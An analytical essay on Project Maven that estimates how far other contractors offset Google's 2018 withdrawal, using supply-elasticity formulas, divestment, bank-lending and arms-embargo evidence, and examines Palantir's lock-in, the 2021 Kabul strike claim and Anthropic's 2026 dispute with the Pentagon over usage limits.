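American forces used the platform on a far larger scale against Iran in 2026. Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Manson writes that the military could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before it had computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once the platform also had large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Even the roughly 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war would have used only about a fifth of that capacity.

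The strike totals are weak evidence of what Maven contributed, because they also reflect the number of aircraft and missiles in the region and the targets that planners had chosen before the war. Manson herself cautioned that the pace of the first day need not have been due to AI. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that people who watched it had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Still, by 2026 American commanders were relying on Palantir's software in a major war, whereas they had not relied on Maven's software in that way when Google left.

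### Was it a takeover?

Palantir can be considered Google's successor on Maven because of its user interface, while other contractors took over Google's vision models and the job of improving them. Google's engineers had worked on an interface for Maven, and their managers wanted a more ambitious one. According to emails that Gizmodo obtained and Quartz summarised in 2018, Google pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let users click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near-real time. Google never finished the tool, but Palantir's Maven Smart System became something close to it, with weapons functions added.

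Google's exit probably helped Palantir become the supplier of Maven's main platform, because Cukor turned to Palantir only once it was clear that Google would never build his display. Manson describes Palantir as "on the way out" of the Pentagon before Maven hired it, and one member of the Maven team told her that the programme's support "brought Palantir back to life".

That remark credits Maven, however, and Google's exit was responsible only if Cukor would have left Palantir out had Google stayed. He might have brought it in anyway, because he had admired the company for almost a decade and the Maven team liked to give the same task to more than one supplier. Probasco's interviews confirmed that the team had two interface developers at work at various times. Google could have renewed its contract and been competing with Palantir a year later.

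Palantir also had a route back into Pentagon work besides Maven. In 2019 the Army chose it to begin delivering a new version of its battlefield intelligence network (MuckRock, *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*). The award came months after ECS bought the first Maven licences, too soon for Palantir's work on Maven to have helped much, and the company had been fighting for this kind of Army work since its 2016 lawsuit. Without Maven, Palantir would probably have remained a defence contractor, but it might not have become the one whose software every combatant command uses.

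A larger role for Google could have displaced Palantir from that position, but Google may not have held it for long. Cukor wanted the people running operations to use AI directly, rather than leaving it to intelligence analysts alone. Google's employees had objected even to labelling objects in drone video, and a screen for choosing what to bomb would have been much harder to defend to them. Google might have built the map and stopped there, leaving Palantir or someone else to add the targeting workflow. Palantir's role would still have been smaller, because Google would have connected the military's data to the map.

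### Why Palantir is hard to replace

The Pentagon bought from Palantir without competition in 2023 because of those connections. In its notice, the Pentagon wrote that rival systems had "insufficient connectivity" and would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations". An integration is software that fetches data from one source, translates it into a form the platform can use and shows it only to people with the right clearance. Someone has to build, test and get security approval for each one. By then Palantir had worked on Maven for more than four years, under contracts worth over $115 million, so the Pentagon had been paying it to build the connections its rivals lacked.

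The notice is good evidence that changing suppliers would have taken a lot of time and money and hurt performance. It does little to show that Palantir had the best software, since a better-designed platform with few connections would have failed the same test. Outsiders also cannot judge how hard the Pentagon looked for alternatives, because it redacted the names of the company that did the market research and of the data-labelling firms whose chief executives that company consulted.

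Cukor's view of who should own software strengthened Palantir's position. The Pentagon generally expects to own the results of research it pays for, and he was buying Maven's software through a type of contract meant for research. But he argued that companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon had already spent years and billions of dollars developing their products and would never hand them over. His rule, which he says made him hated in parts of the government, was that "platform IP belongs to the vendor, configurations on top are the customer's". Under this rule, as Sankar and Hart explain, Palantir kept the rights to its core platform, and the government got the rights to the Maven-specific logic that runs on top. The government also kept its data.

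A good argument for this arrangement is that software needs constant improvement, and a company that owns its product has a reason to keep improving it and to accept a poor return at first. Probasco found that some firms worked on Maven at a loss or before they had a signed contract, which would have made less sense if they were also giving their products away. The disadvantage is that the customer can't easily replace the company. Another company could maintain Google's vision models after Google left, but if Palantir left, no other company could maintain its platform without its permission. The Pentagon would own configurations written for software it could no longer use.

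The platform's success has since made the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir. More than 100,000 people use the platform, and the older systems they might have gone back to are disappearing. Feinberg has also asked for a plan that may put the platform at the centre of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the armed services. The former senior official who criticised Stanley's demonstration told DefenseScoop that if Palantir became "the platform of platforms" in that network, it "would lock them in for a decade".

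Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, considers this a more lasting problem than a contractor with moral objections. He told Manson that the Pentagon has ways to get a reluctant company to cooperate, but has repeatedly failed to deal with suppliers that become essential and then raise their prices or stop innovating. She replied that it could invite new bids in ten years' time, or try to combine Palantir's platform with a rival's. It has done something like the second with cloud computing, where it first tried to rely on one provider and ended up with four. Others in the military see no point in resisting, and one person told her that eventually the military just has to choose a supplier and stick with it.

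The 2024 contract requires Palantir to bring other companies' AI into the platform, so the Pentagon can still change a vision model without changing the screen where soldiers see the results. This protects the Pentagon if a model maker refuses to work with it, but not if Palantir does. If Palantir had turned Cukor down in 2018, he could have continued with Johns Hopkins and the other competitors, and the military would have lost a prototype that no one yet depended on. If Palantir withdrew today, its replacement would have to rebuild the connections to about 179 data feeds before commanders could see what they see now.

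## How much of a refusal other suppliers make up

Google's vision models were far easier for another company to replace than Palantir's platform would be today. The offset share measures how replaceable a supplier is. It is the fraction of a refusal's direct effect that other suppliers make up, from 0 if they make up none of it to 1 if the buyer loses nothing. Economists have a standard formula for it in ordinary markets and have estimated it for oil. Studies of divestment, bank lending and arms exports give rougher evidence of how easily a buyer can replace a supplier that refuses.

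### The formula

In a market such as oil, many sellers offer nearly the same product at one price. Suppose one of them withdraws a small quantity, *q*. Buyers now want more at that price than sellers offer, so the price rises. Other sellers then produce more and buyers buy less, until the two changes add up to *q*. The offset is the amount the other sellers add, so total supply falls only by the amount buyers give up.

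The split depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases. It is negative, because people buy less when the price goes up, so let *d* be its size without the minus sign. If the market sells *Q* units in total and the price rises by a small fraction *x*, the other sellers add *sxQ* units and buyers cut *dxQ*. The price stops rising when

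*sxQ* + *dxQ* = *q*, which means *x* = *q* / (*Q*(*s* + *d*))

The net fall in supply is the buyers' cut:

*dxQ* = *q* × *d* / (*s* + *d*)

The offset share is the rest, *s* / (*s* + *d*).

Suppose *s* is 2 and *d* is 0.1, so sellers respond strongly to the price and buyers hardly at all. Withdrawing 100 units then removes only about 5 from the market, an offset share of 95%. If both elasticities are 0.5, the same withdrawal removes 50.

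Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula for oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* and use it to dispute the claim that other producers always replace a barrel left in the ground. Full replacement would require either buyers who ignore the price completely or sellers who would supply any amount at the current price, and they consider both implausible. They averaged nine published estimates of the supply elasticity and 21 of the demand elasticity and got 0.42 and 0.33, which gives an offset share of 56%. The average offset was almost the same when they drew at random from those estimates to account for the disagreement among them.

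They also assume that the oil field would otherwise have kept producing. If it was about to close anyway, closing it has no effect, whatever the elasticities. Similarly, refusing a contract has no effect if the company was going to lose it anyway.

### Where military AI differs

The Pentagon is a single buyer, and its sensitivity to price depends on how it budgets. If it has a fixed sum to spend on vision models, a 1% rise in price cuts what it can buy by about 1%, so *d* is about 1. With *s* at 2, other suppliers would make up two thirds of a refusal. If it will buy the models at any price, *d* is 0 and other suppliers would make up all of the refusal, as long as someone will sell. The Pentagon's behaviour after Google left looks more like the second case, since it did not scale back its vision work.

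The supply side fits the formula even less well, because when only a handful of suppliers are capable, the others tend to replace either nearly all of the refused work or almost none of it. Oil producers can each add a few barrels, but a company that has built a good vision model can copy it to every drone feed for very little money, so one willing company might cover the whole need. If no willing company knows how to build the model, a higher price will not change that for some time.

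Oil is also much the same whoever sells it, whereas one company's model may miss twice as many vehicles as another's. Changing suppliers has its own costs, as it would with Palantir's platform. Counting models would miss all of this, because the Pentagon could have as many a year after a refusal as it had before and still be much worse off.

### Counting in months

Time is a better unit than quantity for this kind of loss. A refusal may cost the buyer the months it needs to switch, plus the months by which the successor's product lags behind what the original supplier would have delivered:

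delay = months to switch + months of lag

If a successor needs six months to take over and its software is then four months behind, the refusal delays the buyer by ten months. If the departing supplier gives notice, as Google did, the successor can take over before that supplier leaves, and only the four-month lag remains. Sometimes the replacement turns out to be better, in which case the lag is negative and the refusal may have helped the buyer.

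The significance of a ten-month delay depends on the period considered. Suppose the military needs software of a certain standard and would never get it if nobody replaced the supplier. With a ten-month delay, it has the software for two of the first 12 months, so other suppliers have made up 17% of the loss. Over five years, it has the software for 50 of 60 months, so they have made up 83%. People who disagree about whether a refusal "worked" may therefore be considering different periods.

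Estimates for oil show a similar pattern. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, studied how oil companies responded to 84 production tax reforms between 2000 and 2019, comparing the same companies across countries that taxed them differently. Higher taxes mainly reduced exploration and hardly changed output from existing conventional wells. The researchers then used these responses to model the world oil market up to 2100. If only the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, added a 20-percentage-point charge on oil production, producers elsewhere would make up 16–37% of the reduction in the first five years. By the end of the century they would make up 58–82%, because the higher price would have led them to find and develop new fields. Over the whole period, they would make up 47–73%.

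The evidence for the companies' responses is good, but the offset is a model estimate, and its ranges reflect uncertainty about how much buyers would cut their oil use. The timescale doesn't apply to software, because hiring engineers and training an AI model is much quicker than finding an oil field. But replacing a supplier should still take investment, and therefore time.

Other suppliers make up more of a refusal as time passes. They may make up less if the company had done the work for a long time before refusing, as Palantir's growing hold on Maven suggests.

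### The chance that one refusal is decisive

A company's refusal only delays the work if another supplier eventually accepts it. If every other capable company would also refuse, the refusal prevents the buyer from getting the product, unless the buyer can build it in-house. Suppose that *n* companies could do the work and that each refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others. One company's refusal is then decisive only if the other *n* − 1 also refuse, which has a probability of *r* to the power *n* − 1.

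If one of five companies refuses, and each of the other four independently has a 0.3 probability of refusing, the chance that all four also refuse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If each has a 0.8 probability of refusing, the chance is about 41%.

| Capable companies | Each refuses with probability 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 6% | 41% |
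| 10 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 13% |

The number of companies able to do the work therefore matters as much as their scruples. Plenty of companies could build Maven's drone-video models. The result in the table is very different for a task that only two or three laboratories in the world can do.

Real companies' decisions are linked because they recruit from the same pool of engineers and read the same news, so a scandal or an unpopular war could turn several of them against a contract at once. Suppose that five times out of six the mood is relaxed and each company refuses with probability 0.2, while one time out of six it is hostile and each refuses with probability 0.8. The average probability of refusal is still 0.3. But if one company refuses, the mood is fairly likely to be hostile, and the chance that the other four also refuse is about 18%, compared with 0.8% when the decisions were independent.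 An agreement among companies to refuse together would raise that chance further.

One company's refusal can also make its rivals more likely to accept, because it leaves them a larger contract and perhaps a better price. The chance that a single refusal is decisive is then even lower than the table shows.

A refusal can matter even if it doesn't prevent the work. For example, if the five companies differed in skill and each was three months behind the next best, a refusal by the best one would always delay the buyer by at least three months, even if it prevented the work less than 1% of the time.

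### Selling shares and stopping loans

Divestment is probably the best-studied kind of refusal, and the results are discouraging for people who practise it. When ethical investors sell a company's shares, the price must fall a little to attract other buyers. The lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors, and this makes new projects harder to fund.

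Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how large this effect should be in the United States. It depends on how much money ethical investors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. Ethical investors held less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies. Large portfolios with and without those companies rise and fall together, so other investors need very little persuading to swap one for the other. They calculated that the cost of capital rose by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that, using a trade group's much higher estimate of ethical money, it would rise by 8 basis points, which is still too little to change a company's plans. Ethical investors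 would have to make up more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect.

Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies that joined or left the index tracked by the world's largest social index fund because their environmental or social ratings had changed. They found little effect on the companies' share prices or cost of capital.

*Climate Capitalists*, however, found a much larger difference, using hand-collected data on what companies believe their cost of capital to be. Before 2016, green and polluting firms put it at the same level on average. After that, green firms put theirs about 1 percentage point lower, more than 200 times the effect Berk and van Binsbergen calculated. But governments' concern about climate rose at the same time as investors', so share sales cannot explain the whole difference.

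Investors are easy to replace because one investor's money is as good as another's. The comparison with AI therefore holds best for generic services and much less well for a team of engineers who know the data. For example, if Google had refused only to rent servers to Maven, Amazon's would have done as well. Berk and van Binsbergen also point out that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because plenty of others will fund it. This applies to Maven, since Google's rivals could also see that it might lead to larger contracts.

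Bank lenders are harder to replace than shareholders, since a bank that has lent to a company for years knows things about it that a new lender has to learn. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks that promised to stop financing coal. They found that these banks' coal clients had trouble getting money elsewhere and were more likely to retire their power plants. A draft of the paper put the avoided emissions at about one gigaton of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the published version lowered this to 0.62 gigatons. Even the lower figure is a large effect, while theories of easy replacement predict almost no effect.

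Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found no such effect when they studied bank policies against mountaintop-removal coal mining, in which companies blast away the top of a mountain to reach the coal. Banks introduced the policies at different times, which let the researchers compare lending before and after. On average, neither lending nor mining changed meaningfully, although larger banks and banks under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. This is weak evidence that other lenders easily replace those that refuse, because if most banks went on lending, there was little to replace. The researchers suspect that banks announced the policies to improve their image.

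Elsewhere, North American and Japanese banks have been expanding in sectors that European banks have left, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026). This shows that new lenders do step in, but not how much of the lost lending they replace.

Coal lending is the financial case most like a software contract, because both depend on knowledge that builds up between two particular parties. But a coal company that loses its bank may already have been struggling, while the Pentagon had a growing AI budget and a prime contractor whose job was to find new suppliers.

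### Arms exports

"If we don't sell them arms, someone else will" is an old saying in the arms trade, and people say something similar about Google. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a study by the Stimson Center think tank, covers what happened when the United States cut off or restricted arms sales to Pakistan and Turkey.

Pakistan bought more weapons from China whenever Washington suspended sales, but for decades they were only a partial and inferior replacement. During the Cold War, China could offer mostly small arms and other less advanced equipment. Pakistan could not get an equivalent of its American F-16 fighter jets there, and it made some concessions to Washington to keep them flying. China's weapons have since become much better, and the two countries now build a fighter together.

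After Turkey bought a Russian air defence system despite American objections, the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey threatened to buy Russian jets but kept pressing for more F-16s, because it had built its maintenance and logistics around them. Defense One (2023) notes that a country used to American weapons needs time to build a parallel support system for another supplier's, and that its forces may be less ready to fight in the meantime. Refusals were also correlated, since other NATO members often suspended sales when Washington did, so Turkey had fewer alternative suppliers than the number of arms makers would suggest. But an American embargo in the 1970s had already pushed Turkey to build its own arms industry, and over the following decades the share of its equipment that came from abroad fell from 70% to 30%.

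We cannot tell from two cases what usually happens. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Brzoska 2008) looked at 74 embargoes between 1990 and 2005 and found a notable effect on the target's arms imports in about 30% of them. Embargoes by several countries worked better than those by one. The 30% measures how often imports changed noticeably, not by how much, so it is not an offset share. It may also be too high, because some targets that seem to be importing less may be getting weapons across a border. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt 2021) found that arms imports rise in the neighbours of countries at war and under embargo, which is what we would expect if exporters were sending weapons around the embargo.

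Armed drones are the closest case to Maven's subject. After the United States refused to sell the United Arab Emirates an armed version of its Predator drone, the Emirates bought the Chinese Wing Loong II, as The Economist's *Predator pricing* reports. China also sold armed drones to Egypt, Jordan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, while Israel, Turkey and Iran offered their own models. In April 2018 the Trump administration began loosening its export rules to win back customers. The buyers had got armed drones despite the refusal, but they apparently still preferred American ones. The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies Middle East policy, expects the American MQ-9 Reaper to be in great demand as the rules loosen further.

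Arms sales resemble military AI more closely than oil or shares do, because the buyer is a government with a security need, the products differ in quality, and switching suppliers is slow and expensive. But the party refusing to sell arms is usually a government, and when the US government blocks a sale, it blocks every American manufacturer. Google's decision bound only Google, so Microsoft and Amazon remained free to sell to the same customer. Other suppliers should therefore find it easier to make up for one company's refusal than for one country's arms embargo.

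The Emirates could turn to China, but the Pentagon cannot buy its targeting software there, so it can only replace an American AI company with another that it trusts with classified data.

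## What Google's exit did to Maven's capability

The Pentagon had many other American companies to turn to when Google said it would leave. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all competed for the Maven work, according to PBS News Hour. Current and former officials told the Center for Public Integrity that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work after Google's announcement. Google's exit therefore had almost no chance of stopping the military from getting computer vision for its drones. It could still have affected when the software became useful and how good it was, but there is less evidence on both.

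### What carried on

The best reason to think the effect was small is that the Pentagon kept the models. Google's algorithms supported American forces in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and Maven went on using them afterwards. Manson has since told The Wire China that the start-up Xnor.ai kept them running, which confirms what press reports had only suggested. Drone analysts therefore had the same software the day after Google's contract ended, but they lost whatever Google's engineers would have added later.

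Kraus reports that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google was under contract for that whole year, so this growth can't show how Maven did without the company. It does show that much of the programme had little to do with Google, since by then Maven's algorithms were also analysing text, photographs, security-camera video and footage from blimps.

In his 2020 study for Tech Inquiry, Poulson addressed the broader claim that Silicon Valley was turning its back on the military. He gathered public records of federal contracts from the start of 2016 to July 2020 and ranked companies by how much business they did with each of about two dozen agencies. The value of a contract is often ambiguous (Microsoft's JEDI cloud contract could have been worth anything from $1 million to $10 billion), so he ranked each company by three measures of value and kept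 its highest ranking. For ten companies and research organisations, he also read thousands of entries by hand to find sales made through intermediaries. Including these sales made the biggest difference to Amazon, which sold most of its cloud services to the government through other firms, including ECS.

Of the well-known technology companies Poulson studied, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and police contracts. He concluded that the national security establishment had "dramatically overreacted" to Google's decision.

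His ranking is good evidence that companies were willing to work for the Pentagon, but not that they had the skills Maven needed. Dell, AT&T and Verizon rank high in it, and a company can sell the Pentagon computers or phone lines without knowing how to find a truck in drone video. The subcontracts that paid Microsoft and Amazon to build drone-video models are much better evidence of skill.

Poulson also quotes Michael Brown, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In July 2019 Brown called the coverage of Maven "overblown" and pointed to Amazon and Microsoft as companies that still supported the government. Brown's job depended on good relations with technology companies, so he had a reason to play down the dispute. His comment was also about the press coverage, which could have been overblown even if Maven had lost six months.

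### Alarm in 2018, calm in 2019

Officials sounded much more worried at the time. Tadjdeh reported in *Google Versus The Pentagon* that current and former officials feared "disastrous effects" from the withdrawal. Robert Work, who had created Maven, said he was "alarmed", according to Engadget (2018). Kraus, summarising Manson's book, calls the episode "a major setback". None of them estimated how much time was lost.

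Internally, the Pentagon seems to have worried mostly about what would happen next. The Center for Public Integrity quotes a 28 June 2018 memo to roughly 50 defence officials, which warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative" and risked alienating experts it would need for later AI projects. The department could have had that problem even if Maven was on schedule.

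Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that the military would use AI whether or not Google helped. Without the best engineers, he said, it would pay someone "far less capable" to build "a far less capable product", and the resulting mistakes could endanger troops. Lynch recruited engineers for the Pentagon, and warning of a talent shortage helped him do so. His description might have fitted some of the smaller start-ups on Maven, but it is hard to apply to Microsoft or Amazon.

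The Pentagon had also never had the Google engineers it most wanted. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor first approached DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, but got no reply. He then tried Google Brain, Google's other main research group, without success. Google Cloud took the job because it was looking for customers. Its engineers may have been excellent, but Cukor's praise of Google as the "global A team" is weak evidence of what he lost in 2019, since most of that team had never worked for him.

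Eight months after Google left, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's former director, sounded almost relieved about the exit. In FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary...’*, he says that Google had delivered "products we were very pleased with", and that it was better for the company to leave when it did than on the verge of a conflict. He was sharing a stage with Google's Kent Walker and wanted the company's help again, so he was unlikely to complain. Still, his remarks suggest that the Pentagon valued Google's work but did not urgently need it in 2019.

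Apple's purchase of Xnor.ai in early 2020 interrupted the work a second time. Any estimate of how much Google's exit hurt Maven should include this interruption, because Xnor.ai would not have been maintaining Google's models if Google had renewed its contract. The damage depends on whether Maven still relied on those models. Microsoft and Clarifai had been paid for drone-video work since the previous summer, and if their models were already better, Maven lost very little. If not, another team had to learn Google's software less than a year after the first handover.

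### What else held Maven back

Losing a supplier delays a programme only if the programme is waiting for that supplier. Suppose a drone unit can start using Maven once three things have happened: the model is good enough, which takes until month *M*; the software is connected to the unit's systems and has security approval, in month *C*; and the analysts are willing to use it, in month *U*. Then

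start date = the latest of *M*, *C* and *U*

If the model would be ready in month 10 but the connection only in month 16, the model could be delayed by six months and the unit could still start using it in month 16. With a nine-month delay, the unit would start three months later.

Maven was often held back by the difficulty of connecting it to existing systems and getting analysts to use it. The team sent its first algorithms to Baladogle, a base in Somalia, partly because a failure there would upset few people. The algorithms did not work well with the base's older systems, and without cloud computing the team had to get them through a long series of cybersecurity checks. Manson told Hendrix that the special operators soon gave up on the flickering labels. They disconnected the software, which Kraus quotes Manson as saying "may as well have been in a closet".

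The team then sent someone who understood drone-video analysis to work beside the operators and persuade them to try again. Together they adjusted details such as how to mark a person on screen, with a box or with a solid blob that might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Eventually, during a live raid, the software found someone hiding in the bushes whom the analysts had all missed. This won over some sceptics, but more than half of the detections were still wrong, and Manson says Maven remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

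The team also had trouble getting data to train the models. Manson told The Wire China that the team had several years of old drone video, stored in cupboards, but could not use it with current systems. It had to persuade other parts of the military to let it collect new footage. At first, volunteers from the armed services labelled the images, but their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial labelling companies did better, to varying degrees. The team also struggled to tell whether an algorithm was an improvement on human analysts, because nobody had measured how accurate the analysts were.

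Google could have done little about most of this, since its engineers could not grant security approvals or order a helicopter unit to share its video. However, the operators had disconnected the software because it was bad, so *U* partly depends on *M*, because users adopt a better model sooner. Google's engineers were building software to track objects in drone video, and following an object from one frame to the next is a standard way to stop labels flickering.

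The models that failed in Somalia were probably not Google's. Maven was deployed there by the end of 2017, but under Google's timeline, military analysts would not start testing its product until June 2018. Google may therefore have been working on exactly the improvement the operators needed.

Cukor's way of working made the loss of engineers more serious. Manson writes that Cukor insisted on putting minimally tested systems into real wars because he thought only use would make them reliable. This approach works if someone can act on users' complaints. A start-up still learning how Google's model works will take longer to act on them than the people who built it.

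Any lead Google's engineers gave Maven would have been temporary, though. Models trained on desert footage fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30% until the companies retrained their models on new images. An extra six months of work on video from Afghanistan would have helped little by then.

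### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, as General Kenneth McKenzie later admitted in a news conference reported by Coffee or Die. The dead included Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for a terrorist. Maven was not used in the strike, and one member of its team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the programme.

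A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". The team member's claim is at least specific enough to test. It depends on the three conditions given earlier (a real delay, Maven running on those drones' video, and software that detected what the crew missed) and on someone believing the software in time to stop the strike.

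Google's exit plausibly delayed Maven, but it is harder to show that Maven would otherwise have been running on those drones, because nobody has explained publicly why it was not. It had been in use at several Afghan sites three years earlier, so the reason may have been a decision about which units would get it or the hurried withdrawal, and Google's engineers could not have changed either. If Google's exit delayed Maven by six months, the software that the team member imagines over Kabul in August 2021 is roughly what Maven actually had in February 2022, when its models failed to recognise tanks in Ukraine. They would probably have done better in Kabul, which in summer looked much more like their training footage, but the system was not yet dependable.

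The Intercept (2021) noted that the strike forced the government to disclose more about how it makes such decisions. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, presented his review that November and blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The people directing the strike expected an attacker in a white Toyota Corolla and read Ahmadi's ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Software that correctly labelled the car and the people would not have corrected that mistake.

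There was also no shortage of people watching. Maven was originally meant to help analysts who had more video than they could watch, but as many as six Reaper drones had followed this one car for eight hours, according to Geographical Imaginations (2023).

One of Said's findings does help the team member's case. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although Said stressed that a viewer would have had to be looking for it. A good detector might have picked up the child, much as Maven picked up the person in the bushes, but only if it could tell a child from an adult or at least draw attention to another person near the car.

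The warning would then have had to reach the ground force commander, who gave the final authorisation, within about two minutes and through communications that Said found inadequate. It would also have had to convince people already sure of their target, who might have learned from experience that Maven's labels were often wrong.

If each of the four conditions has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole claim has a 1 in 16 chance of being true, or about 6%. Even odds seem generous for Maven running on those drones and for the software noticing what the crew missed. Better software might have saved ten people in Kabul, but the evidence is far too weak to support the team member's claim that they "would have been alive".

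### Claims that cannot both be true

Google's exit could have led to deaths only if analysts had worse tools, at least for a time, than they would have had with Google. Critics of the decision sometimes say both that it led to deaths and that it changed nothing because other companies did the work, but these claims contradict each other if they are about the same software over the same period.

The Star's *Google's decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018), an opinion piece from the week after the announcement, called the exit a defeat for "the cause of limiting civilian casualties in war". Robert Work said that the technology might lead to the military "taking a shot" but "could easily save lives". Both points count against Google only if its exit delayed Maven or made it worse, so Google deserves less blame if Microsoft and Amazon replaced it easily.

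Lynch avoided the contradiction by saying that the military would get its AI regardless, but that the AI would be worse. A critic can also avoid it by arguing that Google's exit led to deaths in 2019 but made no difference to the military's capability by 2026.

Google's defenders have the same problem in reverse when they say that the refusal restrained the military and did no harm. A six-month delay to Maven would have delayed the detection of bystanders as well as targets. Poulson's evidence that plenty of companies were willing to replace Google is a good answer to the charge that the refusal endangered national security, but it is also evidence that Google restrained the military very little.

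Defenders can still argue that Maven would have done more harm than good in the months lost to the delay. One reason, which Kraus mentions, is that commanders who can find targets more efficiently may order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. This position is coherent, but it needs evidence about how American forces used Maven in 2019 and 2020, and almost none is public. Without that evidence, defenders who accept that the delay was real should also accept that some people may have died because of it.

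### How long was the delay?

The estimate below compares what happened with a scenario in which Google renewed its contract and kept a similar team on drone video. Like the earlier formula, it adds the months spent switching suppliers to the months by which the successors lagged. It also includes the interruption caused by Apple.

The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that under at least one of the contracts it examined, the developers produced an improved algorithm every six months, and that the programme as a whole worked in 90-day sprints. If the drone-video work kept to the same schedule, a supplier that missed a full cycle would have delayed Maven by about six months.

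| Source of delay | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before a successor began new development | 0 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Successor's lag behind Google | 0 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Loss of Xnor.ai | 0 months | 0 months | 3 months |
| Total | 0 months | 4 months | 13 months |

The low case assumes that Microsoft and others were already improving rival models before Google left, or that Maven was waiting for data and connections anyway. The high case treats the four months between the end of Google's contract and the first recorded payment to Microsoft as a real pause in development, then adds a full cycle for Microsoft to catch up and one sprint lost when Apple withdrew Xnor.ai. The middle case assumes a short gap and one sprint of catching up.

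The delay was probably in the lower half of the range. Google gave nine months' notice, ECS had a new contract in place six months before Google left, and Microsoft had been involved in Maven since early on. Google's team might also have slowed down if it had stayed, because some of its engineers, according to Shanahan, felt ostracised by colleagues. The delay could have been longer than 13 months only if Microsoft and the others needed more than one cycle to match Google, and nobody involved has publicly said they did.

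These figures cover the drone-video models, not the display that Cukor wanted from Google. He lost up to nine months on the display, from when Google signed its contract in September 2017 to when it announced its exit the following June. But Palantir probably had a pilot ready before Google's contract ended, and its platform did more than anything Google had built.

With a four-month delay, other suppliers would have made up two thirds of the loss in the first year after Google left, and about 95% of it over the seven years to March 2026. With a 13-month delay, they would have made up none of it in the first year and about 85% over the seven years. These estimates assume that Maven would never have got equivalent models if nobody had replaced Google. They also leave out any lasting difference in quality, which no public test results measure.

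The Pentagon almost certainly has the records to narrow this range. The Inspector General's office completed a classified evaluation of Maven on 8 November 2019, eight months after Google left, and it may cover the handover. Accuracy scores for the drone-video models on the same test footage, from before and after March 2019, would be more useful. If the scores kept rising through 2019, the delay was close to zero, and if they stayed flat until early 2020, it was near the top of the range. The date Maven retired Google's models would show whether Apple's withdrawal mattered. For the Kabul claim, the first record to look for is a list of the drone feeds Maven was running on in August 2021, with the reasons it excluded those over Ahmadi's car.

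## The second case: replacing Claude in 2026

Most records that would show how much Google's exit delayed Maven remain secret. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 left better evidence, because the company sued and the government had to give the court its emails and memos. Officials also told reporters how replacing Claude was going.

Claude is a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Its job in Maven was different from that of Google's vision models, which found objects in video. But the Pentagon again faced the problem of replacing a supplier that would not do everything it wanted.

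### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its commercial rules, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks targets without human intervention.

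In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. This was a conditional refusal, the option Google passed over in 2018 when it let its contract lapse.

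Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the first reason, but they strengthen the second because they make mass surveillance easier.

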